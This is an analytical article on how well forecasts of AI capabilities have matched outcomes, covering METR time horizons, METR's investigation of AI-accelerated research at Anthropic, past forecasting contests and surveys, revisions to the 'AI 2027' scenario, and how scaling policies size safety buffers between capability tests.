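It is harder to establish how much tools alone contributed. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, programs that let models work directly on a user's code, and criticizes METR for not testing them. But METR lists both among the scaffolds it chooses from, and its *Notes* include a February 2026 post on measuring time horizons with them. The models also improved over those months, so users' impressions cannot separate the two effects.

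Plotting results against release date avoids part of the problem, because the trend then includes whatever developers did to improve their models. But some of those improvements can't continue at the same rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, notes that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because by then reinforcement learning would make up a sizeable share of developers' compute spending.

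Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, then increases that amount tenfold each year while its total training compute triples. The share grows to 3%, 11% and 37% over the next three years, and would have to exceed 100% in the fourth. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. A forecast that extends the earlier trend past that point will be too high unless some other improvement makes up the difference.

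The slowdown had not appeared in METR's data by November 2026, when horizons were still growing about tenfold a year. This does not refute the argument, since the predicted period lasts another year, but a forecast for 2026 that assumed the slowdown would have been too low.

### Changes in the pace of progress

The best-documented change of pace came in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster that April. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October. At 1.9 times its old pace, the best index score rises as much in two years as it previously would have in 3.8, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend from April 2024 would have been almost two years of old-pace progress behind by April 2026.

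A change in a trend's growth rate is hard to measure soon after it happens. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On the company's own version of Epoch's index, the scores of a long series of earlier Anthropic models lay close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview scored well above it. Anthropic calculated the new growth rate by fitting one line to the models before a chosen break and another to those after it, and published results for two possible breaks.

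| Where the trend breaks | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The estimated pace before the break barely depends on where it falls, because many models determine it. The pace after a break at Opus 4.6 depends almost entirely on two models announced two months apart. Forecasting AI Futures, reading the scores off Anthropic's graph, puts the difference between them at about 8 points. A rise of 8 points in two months is 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the same rise would have been 24 points a year. (The published 67.4 implies a somewhat larger jump, so the reading may be slightly off.)

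Extending the two lines for a year gives forecasts 39 points apart. For comparison, GPT-3.5 (March 2022) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) are 35 points apart on Epoch's scale, which is similar but not identical.

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and the new model was back on the earlier trend. This fits the view that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, perhaps because it came from a larger class of model, although Opus 4.7 may have come too soon to benefit from Mythos Preview's use in AI research. Anthropic said it had interviewed the people involved and could confidently attribute the gains it identified to human research rather than AI assistance, but it did not publish the details. Forecasting AI Futures concluded that the jump was probably an outlier.

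### METR's investigation of Anthropic

If AI speeds up the development of further AI, a forecast that assumes a steady trend will be too low by a growing amount. To investigate whether this was happening, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They published their findings on 5 November.

METR judged from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main published measurement covers only scores on Anthropic's index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier pace was about 15.5 points a year, so that interval would imply a rise of 23 to 43 points over the next year.

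Unreleased models affected the result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The company had reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and was otherwise unchanged. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included, so outsiders may notice a change of pace months after the developer can.

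METR estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up as of October. At twice the old pace, this implies that Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before even without the assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI assistance as the main cause, since the speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

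Staff also reported large productivity gains, but these are difficult to turn into a rate of progress. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, a team that works 12 times as fast would not make progress 12 times as fast, because research also requires compute for experiments.

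Two earlier estimates show how much depends on this conversion. When staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that the fourfold gain alone would speed up progress 1.75 times. A simple formula can represent both views:

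speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)^a

Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent a of about 0.19, and Greenblatt's implies about 0.40. A twelvefold gain in productivity would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 or 2.7, respectively. Both are within METR's range, so even an accurate survey could not narrow that range much.

Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say which ones depended on the missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up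 would reveal commercially sensitive information and help others go faster.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic understated the acceleration in its public risk report in August. Anthropic said then that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It has since stated, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed its own threshold of two years of progress in one.

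### Other explanations for the speed-up

Toby Ord interprets the public scores as showing a smaller speedup that AI assistance might explain. Larger training runs often bring a one-off improvement, and Mythos Preview came from a much larger run. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

One year of data is hardly enough to tell a jump from a steeper line. Suppose an index used to rise by 15.5 points a year. At 1.9 times that pace, it rises by about 29 points in a year. With a jump of 8 points and 1.4 times the old pace, it rises by about 30. If both patterns continue without another jump, they are 15 points apart after three years, or about a year of progress at the old pace. The choice between them therefore matters much more for forecasts several years ahead than for a forecast of the next model.

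Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That judgment should carry some weight, since METR saw the evidence and has no obvious reason to exaggerate it. But its researchers said that they and Anthropic's staff were very unsure how to interpret the data, so the unpublished evidence does not settle the question.

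Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own earlier ones, and METR acknowledged that the company's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач (2026)*, a Russian news article, reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for leading models since late 2024. The two indexes may use different tests, but these figures are not evidence that every leading developer has doubled its pace.

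Other public evidence is mixed. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the catching-up explanation with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by the result. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, although their analysis does not determine how much came from AI.

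Anthropic's index also measures tasks that are easy to score, and progress on them may overstate progress elsewhere, but it can understate it too. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

A real acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but a lasting doubling is much less certain, and the 80% attribution to AI is close to impossible for outsiders to assess. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding because its view changed several times during the investigation. Even a forecast based on the new pace will be too low if better models keep making research faster, but it will be too high if the jump at Mythos Preview was responsible for much of the rise.

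### The difference between test tasks and work

A forecast can correctly predict test results and still be wrong about when models will do useful work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses METR's own account to list several differences between its tasks and real ones. Software scores every METR task, so the tasks need clear answers. The model doesn't have to work with or compete against other agents, and it rarely has to conserve a limited resource. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

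Scoring is the easiest of these differences to test. METR reports that success rates fall substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. In a March 2026 study listed in its *Notes*, METR examined software changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. METR cautions that the agents might have done better with more elicitation or human feedback.

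Dividing every time horizon by the same number does not correct for maintainers rejecting solutions that pass automatic tests. If maintainers rejected half of all passing solutions at every task length, they would accept at most 50% of the model's solutions, even if every solution passed. A model with a 50% horizon of many hours on the automatic tests would then have no 50% horizon by the maintainers' standard. In practice, the rejection rate probably depends on the length and kind of task, and may fall as models improve, so a forecaster has to measure it repeatedly.

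OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents succeed without further help on real tasks that researchers give them.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far lower than METR's horizons would suggest, but they have risen at a similar pace. The odds of success grew by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. METR's trend, with a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, would give a factor of about 3.2 over the same seven months. This is some evidence against Witkin's conclusion, because METR's trend matched the growth in success at real work, though not the level.

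The comparison is rough because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The true improvement is larger than it looks if they assign harder tasks as agents improve, and smaller if they learn to choose tasks that suit the agents. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The odds of success were 11 times as high for monitoring as for writing that code, a difference that would take about 15 months to close on METR's trend. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

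### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that the gap between AI performance on tests and in real work is very large and growing. Naam compares 80% horizons, the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Naam estimates this horizon for the newest models from their scores on Epoch's index, using a rule of thumb from METR's data that the horizon doubles with every five points. For OpenAI, the estimate is 33 times as long as the horizon of its agents in real research, which Naam puts at 16 minutes. For Google, the estimate is 41 times as long as the observed 9 minutes.

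The 16-minute estimate already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. Some tasks fail because a researcher gave unclear instructions, asked for something impossible or gave the agent faulty tools. Naam assumes these problems caused a share of the failures and raises the success rates accordingly. Naam reports that uncertainty about the size of this adjustment has little effect on the overall conclusions.

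The 80% horizon is especially sensitive to this assumption. Fitting a logistic curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a slope of 0.46. If 10% of the tasks at every length were impossible for reasons unrelated to the model, correcting for them would almost double the 80% horizon. If 20% were impossible, the 80% horizon would more than triple. The 50% horizon would change much less, growing by about a third if 10% were impossible. Naam's choice of 80% therefore makes the answer depend on how many tasks were faulty, which is hard for outsiders to know.

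The same method helps explain why Naam finds such slow growth. The next table shows the results of applying it to OpenAI's figures for both months, without adjusting for faulty tasks.

| Estimated from OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% horizons are extrapolations to much shorter tasks than OpenAI's figures cover, so the exact minutes mean little, but the pattern matters. Agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve and held back the 80% horizon. Faulty tasks could produce the same pattern, because even better models cannot complete them, so they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Naam is right that the gap at 80% has been widening, but this is weaker evidence that agents'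 underlying abilities have fallen further behind the forecasts.

The figures Naam compares may also measure human time differently. METR timed newcomers to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small test. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the code, a task it puts at two hours could take ten hours or more on METR's scale. Naam accepts that forecasters expected a gap of up to tenfold for this reason, which would leave a factor of about 3.3 to explain.

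Part of that remainder may come from the rule of thumb, which extends METR's data to models that METR's older tasks could not measure well. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's adjusted figure instead of 33 times. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's agents in October were using newer models.

How much a gap delays practical use depends on whether it keeps growing. If it stays at 33-fold and horizons double every 3.6 months, real work lags the benchmark by about 18 months. With a 3.3-fold gap, the lag is about 6 months. But if the 80% horizon for real work kept growing 1.3-fold every seven months, as estimated above, it would take about eight years to increase 33-fold. A forecaster who expected dependable help with research after 18 months would then be wrong by more than six years.

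## How past forecasts compared with what happened

Enough forecasts of AI capabilities have reached their target dates since 2021 to show how they go wrong. A forecast can get the direction wrong, predicting growth where there is none or stability where there is change, or it can get the direction right but the speed wrong. Its range can also be too narrow, so that the result falls outside limits the forecaster considered nearly certain. Most forecasts of test scores got the direction right but underestimated the speed, and the worst also gave ranges that were too narrow.

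### The 2021 contest on mathematics and exam questions

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Professional forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model in 2021 scored 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% a year later, and the result was 50.3%. They had not expected scores above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions.

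The forecast of 12.7% accuracy on MATH was too low because Google published a record result, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecast came due. The previous record was about 7%, so with a deadline one day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. A trend line based on model size would not have predicted the jump either, because MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. It would also have left out the effect of Minerva's extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text.

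Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast, meaning they had given about a three-in-four chance that the best score would still be lower in 2026.

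Results on the other two benchmarks were within the plausible part of the forecasters' ranges. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower on recognising deliberately altered images. If four ranges each have a 90% chance of containing the result, and the errors are independent, two or more misses happen about 5% of the time. But both misses were on tests of language models in the same year, so they are weaker evidence against the forecasts than two independent misses would be.

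Steinhardt made personal forecasts for the following year, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with several others. The MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed MMLU by a wide margin.

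A separate tournament had collected forecasts for 2024 from AI experts and from superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on other subjects. Steinhardt could not yet score these in 2023, so he compared them with the Metaculus forecasts at the time. Those forecasts gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the AI experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. A well-chosen 95th percentile should have a 5% chance of being too low, so both groups' ranges looked too narrow, especially the superforecasters'.

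### Benchmark scores at the end of 2025

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published their trend-based forecasts of scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. Around the start of 2025, 421 people had forecast end-of-year scores on the same three benchmarks and two others in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

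| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Trend forecast | Survey median | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, or 72% with OpenAI's o3 | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60, or 0.61 with o3 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% |
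| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | None | 40% | 40.7% |

The trend column shows the high-elicitation forecasts for the first two benchmarks, because the results come from the best systems available. RE-Bench had only a low-elicitation forecast, and its result covers five of the seven tasks.

On SWE-Bench Verified, both methods gave forecasts six or seven points too high. Survey respondents had argued that developers were working hard to raise that score, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Both arguments were reasonable, but the models Epoch AI had tested could solve only 87% of the problems between them. On Cybench, both methods' forecasts were much too low. Some respondents expected the benchmark to be hard and did not extend its past trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

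The methods differed most on RE-Bench, where the survey was almost exactly right and the trend forecast was far too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts would be too low if reasoning models spread, which happened during 2025. Models matched the experts' score of 1 about a year earlier than forecast, though within the 95% range. That range covered nearly eight years, so the actual date was likely to fall inside it, and it gives a developer little help with planning.

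Forecasts of danger were less accurate than forecasts of scores. The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas during 2025. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. The average squared error of these estimates was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that would have come from answering 50% to every question. On weapons, many respondents correctly doubted that models would invent new threats, but they did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Three questions about one company's classifications are weak evidence, but they are the survey's closest measure of the abilities that safeguards are meant to address.

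### The time horizon at the end of 2026

Several people forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the best model at the end of 2026, so their forecasts can be compared with the trend and with one another. In late 2025, METR staff answered an informal poll, with 10 or 12 responses per question. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours, provided that METR still reported a comparable figure.

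On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that the trend since 2019 pointed to just under 20 hours, and that Cotra set the median a little higher because recent growth might be faster. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. With ten months of the year left, Cotra considered 24 hours much too low and guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours.

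| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Made in | Central estimate | Range or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | Late 2025 | About 10 hours | None |
| Doubling every four months | Late 2025 | About 26 hours | None |
| METR staff | Late 2025 | Slightly over 20 hours | 68% over 16 hours, 29% over 32 hours |
| Long-run trend, as Cotra calculated it | January 2026 | Just under 20 hours | None |
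| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours (20th to 80th percentile) |
| Cotra, revised | By early March 2026 | Over 100 hours | None |

The first two rows extend the 2 hours 42 minutes of the best model METR had measured when its staff answered the poll.

In its November 2026 update, METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on its new tasks with checkable answers. By that measure, Cotra's original forecast was very good and the retraction made it worse. But the new tasks differ from the ones Cotra had in mind, and METR cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours on its old tasks, so the true horizon on those could be much higher. The event that METR staff gave a 68% chance has happened. The other event is close, because at the current growth rate the best horizon would pass 32 hours about a month after the November update.

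The retraction relied on a very uncertain measurement. At one doubling every 3.6 months, ten months of growth would raise METR's estimate from 12 hours to 82, and the ends of its interval from 5.3 and 66 hours to 36 and more than 450. Lee noted at the time that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

Cotra had also described ten specific achievements, giving five an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and five a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, five should happen on average. When *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed them in mid-August, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably made a simple story game, and had done mathematics worthy of a leading journal, though perhaps they could not write the paper. Nobody had found an AI that had planned a wedding. Cotra judged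 that achievements were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, but a final count of five or six would be consistent with the original probabilities.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. The title is the year its authors thought most likely, though their medians were generally later. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2030 (80% range 2026 to beyond 2050), and Jurkovic's was 2028 (80% range 2026 to 2040). Three professional forecasters gave a combined median of 2033.

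None of these dates has passed, but the scenario also contains predictions for earlier dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in August 2026 that events were moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. That is a delay of roughly two to five months over the 16 months since the scenario's publication, which is a small error for such an aggressive scenario.

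The scenario's individual predictions vary much more in accuracy. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that the real research tasks AI can complete are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicted. This comparison uses an 80% success rate, so it has the same problems as Naam's 33-fold gap. The scenario's authors had also said that AI performance on real tasks might lag well behind its performance on METR's.

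The forecasters have repeatedly changed their own dates. The table tracks the dates for two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for research staff, and the forecasters expect it later.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Eli Lifland | Daniel Kokotajlo |
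|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Mid-2032 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Earlier by a similar amount to Kokotajlo's | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new model behind the December 2025 dates. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mostly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point, and partly because of new evidence. They had also found a programming error that made the old model's date about nine months too early. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario.

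Within four months, the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited new METR measurements and faster progress in coding. METR's investigation of Anthropic prompted a much larger change in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used its findings in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the original scenario. Three months earlier, even their fastest forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

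If METR is right, this is the clearest error of direction among these forecasts, because the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research and the speed-up was then larger than in their original scenario. Their range was also too narrow. Others made a similar mistake. Ryan Greenblatt, according to thezvi, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But METR's estimate is very uncertain and rests partly on unpublished evidence, so it is a much weaker test of a forecast than a published benchmark score.

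### Eighteen months of forecasts

The widest comparison, Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers spring 2025 to autumn 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus dismissed that forecast as fantasy.

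Todd's record is useful because it includes numerical forecasts made before the results were known. In August 2025, as a member of the LEAP forecasting panel, Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. These two results fell far outside Todd's stated ranges, while the results for Todd's other three forecasts fell within them.

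Forecasts of time horizons and revenue were closer. Most of the panel expected models to have an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Models reached that in April, while Todd's estimate of six hours still looked realistic in October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July.

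Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd set many forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast one continued. Todd also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. Rises from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20% both roughly double the odds of success, so a score that has been doubling can soon gain ten points in the time it once took to gain two.

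### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasts were too high. Besides SWE-Bench Verified and the altered images, AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also have been too optimistic. An older review of AI questions on Metaculus found weak evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred.

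Some famous predictions missed by years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted four as misses: Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, a gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, came true.

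The website and Todd use different standards, so the website's success rate of one in five does not necessarily contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The website counts a prediction as a miss if it has not come true by its deadline. Todd considers how late it was, and suggests that whatever a leader expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. By that standard, a prediction that comes true a year late is only a moderate error about the speed of progress. The website also chooses the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so its success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

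### Trend lines and expert judgement

The direct comparisons here do not clearly favour either extending trends or intuition alone, although *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggests that extending trends has a better record. The trend was closer than the survey by only one point on SWE-Bench Verified and four points on Cybench, while the survey was much closer on RE-Bench. For the 2026 time horizon, the forecasts from METR staff and Cotra were both closer to November's figure than the long-run trend was, but the trend with a four-month doubling time was closer still.

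The forecasters also knew about the trends, so these comparisons do not test intuition alone. METR staff and Cotra both adjusted a trend upwards because growth might have sped up. This made their forecasts more accurate, but they and Todd would have done better to adjust more.

Forecasters who rely only on trends still have to choose where each trend starts, and that choice can change the forecast substantially. FrontierMath scores rose from 2%, the best result before o3, to 40.7% at the end of 2025. If the odds of success had kept growing at that rate, the score would have been about 90% nine months later, close to the actual 94%. The same method gives only 55% if the trend starts with o3, which scored 24% in December 2024.

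Revenue forecasts were also too low. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on old data, when OpenAI and Anthropic alone were already at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would keep growing two to three times a year. Even with the right starting figure, that rate would have given at most $19.2 billion, which is still too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

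### What a few correlated forecasts can show

These forecasts look like dozens of separate tests, but many of their errors have the same cause. Faster progress in reasoning models raises scores in mathematics, coding and hacking together, so one surprise can make many forecasts too low. If n forecasts have errors of similar size and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average error is about as informative as that of

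n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, that is only 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but the example shows why ten underestimates from the same 18 months may be little more than one piece of evidence that forecasts are usually too low.

Rankings of forecasters have the same weakness, because people who always expect rapid progress will look the most skilful when progress is rapid and the least skilful when it is slow. Steinhardt and Todd both ranked AI experts above superforecasters, in periods three years apart. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, but progress was unusually fast in both periods. Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later.

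Even a few forecasts can expose overconfidence. A forecaster who gives a result a 1% chance and then sees it happen has good reason to use wider ranges, even if every other forecast that year failed for the same reason. Correcting the central estimate is riskier, because the next error may be in the other direction. For example, Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours included METR's November figure of 27 hours, but Cotra's revised guess was almost four times that figure.

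## Using forecasts in release decisions, and the arguments for and against

Forecasts of AI capabilities have often been wrong by months or years, but developers still have to decide when to start building safeguards. The leading companies have written policies that define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. They test models only at intervals, so a model could cross a threshold between tests. Some policies therefore set a warning level below the threshold, leaving a safety buffer between the two. To choose the size of the buffer, a company has to forecast how much a model could improve before the next test.

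### How a safety buffer works

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels and placed its own at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it had a 50% success rate on tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

Anthropic committed to testing for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without more pre-training. As a buffer, it aimed for the tests to trigger at about one sixth of the effective compute a model would need to reach the next level.

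Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests trigger from 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, sees no warning and does not test again until 396. The second test triggers, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous:

remaining margin = buffer / test interval = 6 / 4 = 1.5

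Training can continue within that margin while evaluators finish their work. But if the true buffer were only threefold, the model would become dangerous at 300 units, before the second test.

How long these margins last depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold if progress becomes twice as fast. The table converts the 2023 margins into time at both rates.

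| Increase in effective compute | Time at ninefold a year | Time at 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold (the buffer) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Fourfold (the test interval) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 1.5-fold (the worst-case margin) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

A buffer measured in compute also has to become a score on a test. Suppose the odds of success grow in proportion to effective compute raised to the power k. A sixfold buffer then requires

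warning odds = threshold odds / 6^k

For a threshold of 50% success, the warning level is 14% if k is 1, 2.7% if k is 2 and 0.5% if k is 3. To choose a level, evaluators have to forecast k, which is how steeply success will rise. The lower two levels are also hard to detect without hundreds of attempts.

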